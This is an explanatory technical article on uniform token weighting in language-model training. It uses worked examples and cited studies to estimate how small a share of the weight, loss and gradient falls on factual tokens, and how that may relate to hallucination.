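# Uniform token weighting in language model training and the small share of factual tokens

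## How does training weigh each token?

Developers usually train language models with uniform token weighting, which means that every token in the training text counts equally when the model's errors are averaged. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, such as a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. Only some of the tokens in an ordinary sentence determine whether it is true. Several groups of researchers suspect that this is related to hallucination, in which a model produces fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their source.

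Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training uses text that already exists, so the software can look up which token really came next. It takes the probability p that the model gave to that token and computes −log p, the next-token loss (also called cross-entropy or log loss). With the natural logarithm, the loss is 0 nats when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 1/2, and 4.61 when p is 1/100.

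The loss for a text of N tokens is the mean of these numbers:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here x_i is the i-th token, and P is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. Training changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, in small steps that lower L.

The standard loss gives every token the same weight, 1/N, whether the token is "the" or a birth year. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, write a more general formula with a separate weight on each token. The standard loss sets all these weights to 1, which they describe as the typical practice. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, also describe equal weighting as typical in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general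 text. The standard formula also applies to fine-tuning, the shorter training on chosen examples that follows.

N is normally the number of tokens in a batch, the text processed in one step. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, points out that a token gets a larger coefficient in a batch with few tokens than in a full one. The weights are therefore uniform within a step, but across steps only if every batch has the same number of tokens.

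### One sentence, token by token

Suppose the sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815." splits into nine tokens (many models would break "1815" into two), and a model gives them the probabilities below, which are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Token | Invented probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| Lovelace | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| was | 0.40 | 0.92 |
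| born | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| London | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| in | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 1815 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The losses add up to 14.50, and the average is 1.61. More than half of the total comes from "Ada", because almost anything can open a sentence.

If "Paris" replaces "London", with an invented probability of 0.10, and the other eight rows stay the same, the loss at that position rises from 0.51 to 2.30. The sentence is now false, and its average loss has risen by 0.20, from 1.61 to 1.81. If the original sentence instead continues with a comma in place of the full stop, and the comma also has a probability of 0.10, the average rises by 0.22 even though every fact is still correct.

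The same arithmetic applies from the side of training, where the text contains the true sentence and the model may have the wrong idea. Imagine two models that agree on everything except the birthplace. One gives London 0.60 and Paris 0.10, and the other has the two figures the wrong way round. On the true sentence the second model scores 1.81 against 1.61, and that difference of 0.20 is its entire penalty for the wrong city. In a batch of a million tokens, the size that Lin and colleagues used, the penalty comes to less than two millionths of a nat. (An error on any other token shrinks by the same factor, of course.)

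### Which tokens are factual?

A factual token is one whose replacement by another plausible token would change whether the statement is true. "London" and "1815" are factual tokens by this test, but a full stop is not. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example, "Barack Obama was born in 1961", which becomes false if "1961" is changed to "1962". *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar term "critical token" for numbers, dates, names of people and places, and short phrases that state a fact, all of which a writer must repeat almost exactly to get right.

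Other words are harder to classify. In "The drug was not approved", replacing "not" with "quickly" reverses the statement, so "not" is a factual token. But it is also a function word, a grammatical word like "the", "of" or "is", and automatic methods tend to set these aside. "First" and "last" are factual tokens too, since swapping one for the other in "China's last emperor" changes who is meant. So is "founded" in "She founded the company in 1998", because "joined" fits the same slot and makes a different claim. Taggers easily miss verbs like this. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) sorts the tokens of model answers into answers, entities, numbers and function words, and "founded" would fit none of these categories unless it was the answer.

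A tagger that looks for names can make the opposite mistake and mark too many tokens, because whether a token is factual depends on the text before it. In one of the errors that Lee and colleagues collected, a model named Gayle Forman as the author of a novel by Nicholas Sparks. The model went wrong at "Gayle". After "by Gayle", hardly any surname except "Forman" is plausible, so "Forman" fails the replacement test, but the tagger would mark both words. After "John", dozens of surnames are plausible, so "Wayne" would pass.

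"Ada" is the hardest word to classify in the Lovelace sentence. If "Anne" replaces it and the rest stays the same, the sentence no longer states a known fact, so on a strict reading "Ada" is factual. "Born" is too, because "buried" would fit and would be false. But a model writes from left to right, and one that opens with "Anne" has not yet made a mistake, because it can go on to give Anne's details correctly. Lee and colleagues make this point about a false sentence from their own model, "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", in which nothing is false until the last two words.

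Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this distinction into an automatic test for finding doubtful claims in a model's output. They replace a word with each of the model's own most likely alternatives, and a second model compares each result with the original text up to that point. If the new text contradicts the original, the alternative is a rival claim of the same kind. If it means the same thing, only the wording has changed. If it does neither, the alternative would have begun a different statement altogether. They then divide the probability of the original meaning by the combined probability of that meaning and its rivals.

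On the invented figures, "London" has a probability of 0.60 and "Paris" 0.10. Suppose the remaining 0.30 is on words such as "December", which would begin a date (Lovelace was born on 10 December). The method excludes that 0.30, so the model's confidence in the birthplace is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. Of the 0.51 nats of loss at "London", 0.36 come from doubt about whether a place or a date comes next, and 0.15 from doubt about which place. Much of the loss on a factual token can therefore be unrelated to the fact. However, the method misses any doubt about "not", because Fadeeva and colleagues treat every word on a standard list of function words as certain, and the list includes "not".

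*SH2* (2024) instead defines "key tokens" by difficulty, as those the model gives the lowest probability, on the grounds that they carry the most information. It reports that content words are more concentrated among these tokens than function words are. That may hold on average, but in the Lovelace sentence the rule would rank "Ada" first, "born" second and "London" next to last.

### Three kinds of share

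People who say that factual content is "a small part of the loss" can mean at least three things.

The weight share of a group of tokens is the fraction of the total weight it receives. Under uniform weighting, this equals the group's fraction of the token count. If only "London" and "1815" count as factual, their weight share is two ninths, or about 22%.

The loss share is the fraction of the summed loss that the group contributes. "London" and "1815" contribute 1.43 of the 14.50 nats, about 10%, so their loss share is less than half their weight share. Adding "Ada" and "born", as the strict reading of the replacement test would, doubles the weight share to 44% and raises the loss share to 73%. Most of the increase in loss share comes from "Ada", the opening name. Anyone measuring these shares on real text therefore has to decide first whether the subject of a sentence counts as factual.

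The gradient share of a group of tokens is the fraction of the training update that the group causes. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Each training step uses it to adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a sum over tokens, so the gradient is too. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), a paper about making models forget things, splits the gradient into one contribution per token to separate the names and attributes from the surrounding structure.

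This third share is the hardest to measure because each token's contribution has a direction, so two tokens can push the same parameter opposite ways and cancel. A single token's push can also spread to other tokens. When *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) traced the training signal for "1907" at the end of "John Wayne was born on May 26th,", the signal was strongest for "1907" but also reached the tokens for neighbouring years. Training software also rescales the gradient before updating the parameters. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* warns that the coefficients in the loss are not ratios of parameter updates under AdamW, a widely used update rule, because AdamW also uses running estimates from earlier steps. A 22% share of the weight therefore does not mean a 22% share of the update.

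*Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (Hu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two tokens have the same weight, 1/N, but different losses. A slightly out-of-date model is given the text "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest ...". The first name "Rishi" provides the new information, but Sunak was a prominent politician before he took office, so the model may already give his name a fair probability, which would make its loss small. "Reports" tells the reader almost nothing, but its loss is large because the first word of a sentence is hard to predict.

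The same is true of filler words. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives the example of an answer with "umm" before a digit, 5 or 6. Many other words could replace "umm" without harm, so the uncertainty there is high, but the digit determines whether the answer is right.

### From small weight to false sentences

In the explanation of hallucination that builds on this, factual tokens get little weight in training, so the model learns them less well than grammar and phrasing, and therefore writes well-formed sentences with the wrong names, dates and quantities.

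Lee and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. They examined errors that their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, made even when it always picked the most probable token, so that chance played no part. The Forman and Sparks mix-up is one of these errors. The researchers found such errors unsurprising in models "uniformly trained" to predict the next piece of a word rather than to get facts right. They are more specific about the Witwer sentence, saying that training gives every part of it equal weight, although its truth depends more on the later part.

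In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) discuss fine-tuning on legal and medical text. They call the tokens that state the answer the payload, and the citations and stock phrasing around it the scaffold. They argue that when all tokens have equal weight, most of the "loss budget" goes to the scaffold because it has more tokens.

Hu and colleagues tried to keep a model up to date by training it on a stream of new articles, and found that ordinary fine-tuning barely improved its answers to questions about them. They hypothesize that the gradient from the factual tokens gets "drowned out" by the gradient from inherently noisy tokens such as "Reports". Heimann and Jacob describe a different way for factual tokens to have "little weight", which is that the rest of the text outnumbers them. For Hu and colleagues, a factual token may also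 give a weak signal of its own, even in a text where half the tokens are factual.

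## How much of the text, and of the loss, do factual tokens make up?

Anyone with the text and a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) can count the tokens to check the complaint that a fact's surroundings outnumber it. Heimann and Jacob did this for their fine-tuning datasets. One dataset covers 1,176 points of American landlord and tenant law. Each training text consists of "Yes" or "No", a full stop, the word "See" and the citation of a statute. The answer takes one token and the citation 16 on average, so under uniform weighting the answers get 5.1% of the weight and the citations 81.4%. The other 13.5% goes to the words and punctuation in between.

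The payload, meaning the answer tokens, is also small in most of their other sets:

| Training set | Payload | Weight share of the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Housing law questions | "Yes" or "No" | 5.1% |
| Statutes of an invented state | An altered value, such as a notice period | 2.2% |
| Real statutes | A true value that the model had got wrong | 0.9% |
| School mathematics problems | The final answer | 5.1% |
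| Drug labels | An altered dose | 14.9% |

For the invented state, the researchers took excerpts from real eviction laws and replaced one value in each, for example changing a notice period to thirty-seven days. These excerpts average 152 tokens, and the altered value takes up 3.4 of them on average. Excerpts in the set of real statutes average about 260 tokens, and the value takes up just over two.

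In the legal sets and the drug labels, outside rules fix much of the text's form, such as how a citation is written. In general-purpose training sets, the payload can instead make up most of the text. Heimann and Jacob describe it as the majority of the response in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with model-written answers. Giving the payload and the surrounding text equal total weight would then lower the payload's share of the weight.

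Payload is also a narrower category than factual tokens. A citation passes the replacement test, since changing one digit of a section number makes the reference false, and Heimann and Jacob warn that relying on a hallucinated statute could expose someone to a lawsuit. If citations count as factual, the factual share of the housing law set is 86.5% instead of 5.1%. In the mathematics set, the payload is the number at the end, but the working is also full of numbers, and a wrong one there is just as false. The table is therefore best read as showing the share of tokens that the researchers set out to teach. These figures are a lower limit on the share of factual tokens in the wider sense, and are sometimes far below it.

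### Names and numbers in ordinary text

The factual tokens in ordinary web pages aren't labeled, so measuring their share requires a tagger, which makes mistakes with words like "not" and "founded". Word counts give a rough idea of the share to expect. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most frequent words cover 74.4% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% in OpenWebText, two large collections of web text. About three quarters of these frequent words are the same in both collections.

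The remaining quarter of the text is made up of rarer words. Most surnames, small towns and exact quantities must be in that quarter, alongside many ordinary but less common words, such as "gently" or "limestone". Some names and numbers, probably including "London", "John" and "two", are common enough to be on the list. Names and numbers together are therefore likely to be well under a quarter of the text, but the counts don't give a more precise figure. This estimate also leaves out factual verbs and negations, which are mostly common words.

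### How much of the loss comes from common words?

The weight share of a group of tokens depends only on the text and the tokenizer. The loss share also depends on the model, and the two are linked by a simple rule:

$$\text{loss share} = \text{weight share} \times \frac{\text{average loss in the group}}{\text{average loss over all tokens}}$$

A group of tokens that makes up 5% of the text contributes 5% of the loss if its average loss per token matches that of the whole text, and 15% if its average is three times as high.

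In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) present Paloma, a benchmark that tests how well models predict text from 546 domains, such as single subreddits or academic fields. In one analysis, they grouped the loss by vocabulary item instead of by domain. A vocabulary item is one entry in the fixed list of tokens a model can predict. For each item, they calculated the total loss across all its occurrences and the average loss per occurrence.

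The model was Pythia-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and the text came from the 100 websites with the most pages in C4, a filtered copy of part of the web. Frequent items had a lower average loss than rare ones, yet 5% of the items made up roughly half of the total loss because they occur so often. For example, if "the" had a loss of 1 nat each time and occurred 50,000 times in a million tokens, it would add 50,000 nats to the total, while a rare item that occurred once with a loss of 8 nats would add only 8. Magnusson and colleagues report the same overall pattern for other models and other text.

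Kim found something similar with whole words. Across models with different vocabulary sizes, the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for 74% to 78% of the total loss on held-out text. These words also cover about 74% of the tokens, so an average token from the list is about as hard to predict as one from outside it. If the list consisted of easy grammatical words like "the" and "of", its share of the loss would be far below its share of the tokens, so the figures are not evidence that nearly all of the training effort goes to such words.

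The reason is that a frequent word need not be a function word. English has a few hundred function words at most, so a list of 2,500 must consist mainly of nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. It can include "city", "born", "president" and "million", and many of these words determine whether a sentence is true. Some function words, such as "whereupon", are also rare. Kim defines frequent words only by how often they occur, and Magnusson and colleagues use an item's position in the vocabulary list as a proxy for its frequency. Neither grouping separates function words from content words, or factual tokens from other tokens.

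Within the list, the most common words seem to have the lowest loss. For one of the models, Kim gives an average loss of 3.85 nats for the frequent words, compared with 2.99 for the whole text. The first figure seems to count each word on the list once, however often it occurs. Weighting the words by how often they occur, using the shares above, lowers it to about 3.1 nats, because the words at the top of the list have lower losses than those further down.

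Rarer words also make up a smaller share of the loss in larger models. Kim compared Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Paloma text. The 2,500 frequent words made up about 48% of the total loss for the smallest model and almost 70% for the other two. Kim takes this to mean that larger models improve by predicting frequent words better, with little improvement on rare ones.

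However, multiplying out the same figures shows that about three quarters of the improvement from the smallest model to the largest came from words outside the frequent-word list, where most names are, even though every token had the same weight in training. The smallest model averages 4.32 nats per token, with about 2.07 from frequent words and 2.25 from the rest. The largest averages 2.26 nats, with about 1.58 from frequent words and 0.68 from the rest. The loss therefore fell by about 0.5 nats on frequent words and almost 1.6 nats on the others, a difference too large for rounding in the shares to reverse.

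The improvement was uneven across those words. Magnusson and colleagues compared the Pythia models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model did better overall on every domain, but the smaller one had the lower average loss on 8.5% of vocabulary items in text from C4 and on 32.1% in a collection of tweets. These items were more often rare than common, so the larger model's higher loss on them has little effect on the overall average.

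### Which kinds of word are hard to predict?

Sorting words by grammatical class comes closer to separating out factual tokens. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, a study of top-k truncation, a common text generation setting that limits the software to the k most probable tokens. They checked how often the token a human writer had used fell outside the top k.

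The word-class part of the study used 600 passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia, and three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. An automatic tagger labelled each word, and every piece of a word took that word's label. With k set to 10, the writer's choice fell outside the permitted set for 42.4% of the pieces of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, proper nouns and numerals) and 12.0% of the pieces of function words. With k at 50, the figures were 24.4% and 2.7%. The rate was higher for content words in all nine combinations of model and type of text, by a factor of between 3.3 and 3.8 at k = 10.

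These figures describe ranks, but a token's rank sets a minimum for its loss. If a token ranks eleventh or lower, at least ten others are at least as probable. The eleven probabilities sum to at most 1, so this token's probability is at most 1/11 and its loss is at least 2.40 nats. By the same argument, a token outside the top 50 has a loss of at least 3.93 nats. Applying both limits to the percentages above gives an average loss of at least 1.39 nats for pieces of content words and at least 0.33 for pieces of function words. The true averages must be higher, since tokens in the top 10 also have some loss, so the ratio of the two minimums is a poor guide to the ratio of the true averages.

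The table applies the limit for the top 10 to single classes.

| Word class | Pieces outside the top 10 | Minimum average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 54.5% | 1.31 |
| Verbs | 52.5% | 1.26 |
| Adjectives | 52.2% | 1.25 |
| Numerals | 47.7% | 1.14 |
| Proper nouns | 35.4% | 0.85 |
| Nouns | 35.2% | 0.84 |
| Conjunctions such as "because" | 26.0% | 0.62 |
| Particles such as "to" before a verb | 6.7% | 0.16 |

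Proper nouns and numerals are the classes most likely to state a fact, yet adverbs, verbs and adjectives all fall outside the model's top 10 predictions more often. The choice between "quickly" and "soon" is usually one of wording and doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. So a good part of the difficulty of predicting content words has nothing to do with facts.

GPT-2 is small and old by today's standards, and larger models narrow the gap a little. On news, the figure for content words fell from 40.5% with the smallest GPT-2 to 32.5% with the largest of the three, while the figure for function words fell from 11.7% to 9.8%. Both figures would probably be lower for a current model, but the one for content words is likely to remain higher than the one for function words, since grammar restricts function words to a handful of candidates.

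Heimann and Jacob measured the loss of newer models, in nats, on tokens that are clearly factual. Before any fine-tuning, they gave each model a statute up to the point where a value appears and recorded the probability of the true value. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, had an average loss of 2.65 nats per token on the true values, and Llama 3.1-8B, another open model of similar size, had 2.69. For true doses in drug labels, the losses were 0.85 and 1.08. These are lower than Pythia's average loss per token on general text, but the comparison is loose because drug labels are repetitive and widely copied.

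Many facts are easy for a model. When Heimann and Jacob tested Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 1,138 true values from real statutes, each against six false ones of the same kind, the model gave the true value the highest probability 67.7% of the time. Altered values were much harder. Before training, the same model's loss on the made-up values in the invented state's statutes was 4.99 nats per token. If its loss on the surrounding prose were 1 nat per token (a figure assumed for illustration), the altered values would have 2.2% of the weight and about 10% of the loss.

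The loss on a fact also depends on how many answers are plausible. The housing law set includes only questions on which the model gave neither "Yes" nor "No" a probability of 70% or more, after the two were rescaled to add up to 1. Uncertainty about the law itself therefore adds between 0.36 and 1.20 nats of loss, and 0.69 when the model is evenly divided. An undecided model cannot lose much more than that on a yes-or-no question, however important the answer is. An unfamiliar surname has thousands of plausible alternatives, so the loss on it can easily be 6 nats or more.

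Heimann and Jacob report token counts and losses for every class of token in one corpus of computer code. Keywords (reserved words such as "return") make up 0.8% of the tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B-Base has an average loss of 2.83 nats on them, compared with 0.08 to 0.64 for the other classes. These figures imply that keywords account for between 3% and 13% of the loss, at least four times their share of the tokens. Keywords are not factual tokens, but they show that a rare class can make up a much larger share of the loss than of the tokens.

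### Why the first piece of a name costs the most

The fairly low figure for proper nouns has a likely explanation in the way names split into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, but the tokenizer breaks up rare ones. Suppose that "Szymborska", the surname of a Polish poet, splits into four pieces, and that a model reading "The prize went to" gives them these invented probabilities:

| Piece | Invented probability | Loss in nats |
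|---|---|---|
| Sz | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| ym | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| bor | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| ska | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The first piece accounts for 92% of the loss. After "Sz", few well-known names fit, and after "Szym" the rest is nearly certain. The four pieces average only 1.70 nats, and only one of them is outside the top 10. Garcés Arias and colleagues treat every piece as a separate observation, so a long name would count in their figures as one hard token and several easy ones.

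For names, the loss share depends less than the weight share on which pieces the tagger marks as factual. If it marks all four pieces of this name, the name's weight share is four times what it would be if only "Sz" counted. The loss share hardly changes, because "Sz" accounts for 6.21 of the 6.79 nats.

The housing law set has a pattern that fits this reasoning but does not test it. Heimann and Jacob found that shorter stretches of same-class tokens had a higher loss per token. Long citations would have a lower loss per token if the loss from choosing the statute fell on a few tokens and the rest only completed the citation.

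Numbers often follow the opposite pattern. If "1815" splits into "18" and "15", a reader who knows that the text is about the nineteenth century can guess the first piece but not the second. Each group of digits may add new information, which would help explain why numerals fall outside the top 10 more often than proper nouns. Even so, some tokens in a value can be easy to predict. In "thirty-seven days", the hyphen adds almost no loss, and "days" adds little in a passage about notice periods.

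Repetition further lowers the loss on names. A news report may mention a minister ten times, and after the first mention the model can copy the name from earlier text. The later mentions still count as factual tokens by the replacement test, since another name would make the sentence false, but their loss is small. Wang and Cho (2015), in *Larger-Context Language Modelling with Recurrent Neural Network*, found a related effect in an older kind of language model. When they let the model use more of the preceding sentences, its predictions improved most for content words such as nouns, adjectives and verbs. They concluded that the earlier sentences help the model capture a document's theme. How hard a content word is to predict therefore depends partly on how much text comes before it.

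### A worked example with three groups

Together, the findings allow a rough sketch of ordinary text, but with invented numbers. Magnusson et al. and Kim group the loss by frequency, and Garcés Arias et al. group words by class but record ranks rather than loss, so none of the three studies gives a loss share for names and numbers that could be used instead.

Suppose that half of all tokens are function words and punctuation with an average loss of 1.0 nat, 40% are other content words at 2.5 nats, and 10% are factual tokens at 4.0 nats.

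| Group | Weight share | Average loss in nats | Contribution to the average | Loss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words and punctuation | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 26% |
| Other content words | 40% | 2.5 | 1.00 | 53% |
| Factual tokens | 10% | 4.0 | 0.40 | 21% |
| All tokens | 100% | 1.9 | 1.90 | 100% |

In this example, factual tokens receive a tenth of the weight but account for about a fifth of the loss, while function words receive half of the weight and account for about a quarter of the loss. If any group dominates the loss, it is the ordinary content words.

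The result for factual tokens depends heavily on the values assumed for their share of the weight and their average loss. The next table varies the share, using the ones that Heimann and Jacob counted along with the invented 10%, and keeps the average loss of the rest of the text at 1.67 nats. One column keeps the factual tokens' loss at 4.0 nats, and the other uses 2.0, which may be closer to the truth for facts that the model has often seen.

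| Weight share of factual tokens | Loss share at 4.0 nats | Loss share at 2.0 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 2% | 1% |
| 2.2% | 5% | 3% |
| 5.1% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 21% | 12% |
| 14.9% | 30% | 17% |

In every row, factual tokens make up a larger share of the loss than of the weight, by a factor of up to 2.4. This is because the table assumes that factual tokens are harder to predict than average, though "London" and "1815" in the Lovelace sentence were not. The loss share would be smaller than the weight share if factual tokens had a loss below 1.67 nats each, as the true doses in the drug labels did.

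Even if factual tokens have 14.9% of the weight and an average loss of 4.0 nats, 70% of the loss comes from other tokens. To make up half of the loss with 10% of the weight, factual tokens would need an average loss of 15 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in three million.

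## Do tokens with little loss also get little of the learning signal?

A token's share of the loss does not determine how much the token changes the model, because a token's gradient is not proportional to its loss. This is easiest to see at the model's output, where the gradient has a short exact formula.

At each position, the model computes a score (also known as a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Let z_j be the score of token j, p_j its probability, y the token that really came next, and ℓ the next-token loss. Then

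$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Raising z_j a little changes the last term at the rate p_j. It changes −z_y only if j is the correct token. The derivative is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j - t_j$$

where t_j is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Researchers call this list of zeros with a single 1 the one-hot target.

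If the model gave the correct token probability q, the derivative for that token is q − 1, which has an absolute value of 1 − q. The derivatives for the other tokens are their probabilities, which also add up to 1 − q. The absolute values therefore sum to 2(1 − q), which can serve as a measure of the token's push on the model.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss in nats | Push |
|---|---|---|
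| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 2.00 |

It takes 90 tokens predicted with a probability of 0.99 to match the learning signal from one token predicted with a probability of 0.10. A function word that the grammar forces, like "of" after "in front", therefore adds very little. Once the model predicts grammar and stock phrasing well, the number of such tokens hardly matters. This weakens the simplest form of the explanation, in which they crowd out the facts because there are more of them.

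The push also cannot exceed 2, while the loss has no upper limit. In the Lovelace sentence, "Ada" has more than half of the loss but only 19% of the push. "London" and "1815" together have 10% of the loss, 19% of the push and 22% of the weight. For tokens that the model predicts poorly, the share of the push is closer to the share of the weight than the share of the loss is.

The function words in that sentence are not easy to predict, though. The invented probabilities for "was", the two "in"s and the full stop were between 0.30 and 0.70, and these tokens make up 39% of the push. Real text has many such places, where the grammar allows several words.

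### Which tokens stop improving?

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tracked individual tokens through the training of OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a line to each token's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, at successive points in training. They then sorted the tokens by whether their perplexity was falling, rising or no longer changing. The last group grew as training went on, and the researchers' inspection showed that it contained mainly prepositions, determiners such as "the", and punctuation.

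The categories cover only about 60% of the tokens, since the loss on many others fluctuates without a clear trend. Still, the result fits the formula, because the loss on function words settles early and later improvement comes from other tokens.

Xia and colleagues also generated text to which their smallest model assigned a much higher probability than a model with 30 billion parameters did. The text was grammatical but often implausible or unrelated to the real world. Early in training, every model they examined assigned increasing probability to such text. The larger models later reversed this trend, and went further with more parameters and computation, but the smallest model did not reverse it.

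Lin and colleagues did a similar analysis in 2024 with TinyLlama-1B, an open model with about 1.1 billion parameters. They trained it further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, saved a copy after every billion tokens, and measured each copy's loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens.

| Loss during the further training | Share of validation tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
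| Stayed high | 11% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |

The model had little left to learn from about half of the tokens, although they received half of the weight. TinyLlama had already finished its ordinary pre-training, so this share would presumably be lower for a new model. The four categories depend only on the loss, so none of them corresponds to factual tokens.

Lin and colleagues attribute the 11% of tokens with persistently high loss to text that is inherently unpredictable. They also found that the loss on many tokens in both the low and high groups kept fluctuating, and that many of these tokens were noise. They argue that such tokens cause many ineffective updates, so they trained only on selected tokens.

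### Loss that no model could remove

A token can produce a large push without teaching the model anything. In a long record of fair coin tosses, written as "heads" and "tails", the best possible model gives each word a probability of 0.5, so every toss has a loss of 0.69 nats and a push of 1.0, however long training lasts. Each "heads" raises the score of "heads", and each "tails" lowers it. The pushes cancel on average, but in a batch with 100 tosses, chance typically leaves a remainder of about a tenth of the total, which moves the parameters in a random direction.

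The general rule follows from the derivative. Let r_j be the true probability that token j comes next in a given context. Averaged over many occurrences, t_j equals r_j, so the average gradient is p_j − r_j. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones, even though each occurrence still pushes. The average loss splits in the same way:

$$-\sum_j r_j \log p_j = -\sum_j r_j \log r_j + \sum_j r_j \log\frac{r_j}{p_j}$$

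The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, the part of the loss due to real unpredictability. The second is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove. If a model gave "heads" a probability of 0.9, its average loss on the coin record would be 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 would be unavoidable and 0.51 reducible.

A person normally has one birthplace, so almost all the loss from uncertainty about the city is reducible. In the Lovelace sentence, this uncertainty accounted for under a third of the loss at "London". Much of the rest came from the writer's free choice between giving a place and giving a date.

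This leads to a stronger version of the explanation of hallucination. The tokens that compete with the facts are the hard ones that depend on a writer's choice, such as the first word of a sentence, because they keep contributing to the learning signal after the easy words have stopped. Hu and colleagues illustrate this competition with "Reports" and "Rishi".

r_j can't be measured directly from real text because most contexts occur only once. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng et al., 2025) estimates the unpredictable part using Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text. It calculates the entropy of each model's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. On average, larger models have lower entropy. As models grow, the entropy should stay about the same at the start of a sentence, where many words would fit, but fall steadily at the name of a film's screenwriter,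 because larger models know more screenwriters.

The researchers fit a curve to the entropy at each position and extend it to a model of infinite size. They estimate the inherent uncertainty as the level where the curve flattens out. The gap between a real model's entropy and this level is the "residual entropy", which they treat as a warning of hallucination. Running every model at every position would be slow, so they trained a small 70-million-parameter model to predict the curve from the preceding text.

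They used the estimate when generating text, restricting the choice to the most probable tokens where the residual entropy was high and allowing more variety where it was low. This reduced hallucinations in text from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the factuality benchmark of Lee and colleagues. The gap therefore seems to help identify where models go wrong.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that even an infinitely large model might not reach the true distribution, because its training data would be limited. If no document names the screenwriter, the curve could flatten at a high loss, and the model's lack of knowledge would be mistaken for inherent uncertainty. Their small model also can't determine how many screenwriters each film had. It learns roughly that uncertainty should be high at the start of a clause and low where a specific name belongs.

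Entropy also differs from loss when a model is confidently wrong. If a model puts 0.95 probability on the wrong city, its entropy is low and its residual entropy can't be any higher, but its loss on the right city is at least 3 nats. The method is therefore better at finding tokens the model is unsure about than tokens it gets confidently wrong.

### Where a lower average comes from

A more recent experiment shows how unevenly an improvement in average loss can be spread across tokens. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models whose parameters started at random values of different sizes. Smaller starting values led to a lower loss, especially after the researchers adjusted two components of the network that had hidden the benefit in larger models.

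They then compared the probabilities the two kinds of model gave to the correct tokens in 4 billion tokens of validation text. Predictions for most tokens changed little or became slightly worse, while those for a minority improved a great deal. When the researchers divided the tokens into ten equal groups by average loss under the two models, the gains were largest for moderately to highly difficult tokens. The hardest group gained less because it consisted mostly of noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict.

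In their example, a short derivation about a quadratic function, the tokens that improved were the derivative, the slope, the condition that the slope is zero and the resulting critical point. A reader could work out all of these from the preceding lines, which is a different skill from recalling a birth year, so the gain on such tokens is not direct evidence about memorized facts. However, the models with smaller starting values also answered more trivia questions correctly (13.0% against 8.8% at 1.5 billion parameters).

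Hang and colleagues changed the starting values and the network but left the token weights unchanged. Gains can therefore concentrate on a small group of tokens even when all tokens are weighted equally.

### A single fact is rare

The other strong form of the explanation concerns how seldom any one fact appears. Suppose a training set of 10 trillion tokens mentions a fact 100 times, each mention depends on one token, and learning the fact would remove 5 nats of loss at that token. The average loss would then fall by

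$$\frac{100 \times 5}{10^{13}} = 5\times 10^{-11}\ \text{nats}$$

By comparison, if "the" makes up 5% of the text, reducing its average loss by a thousandth of a nat lowers the overall average by 5 × 10⁻⁵, a million times as much. You couldn't tell from the overall average whether the model had learned the fact.

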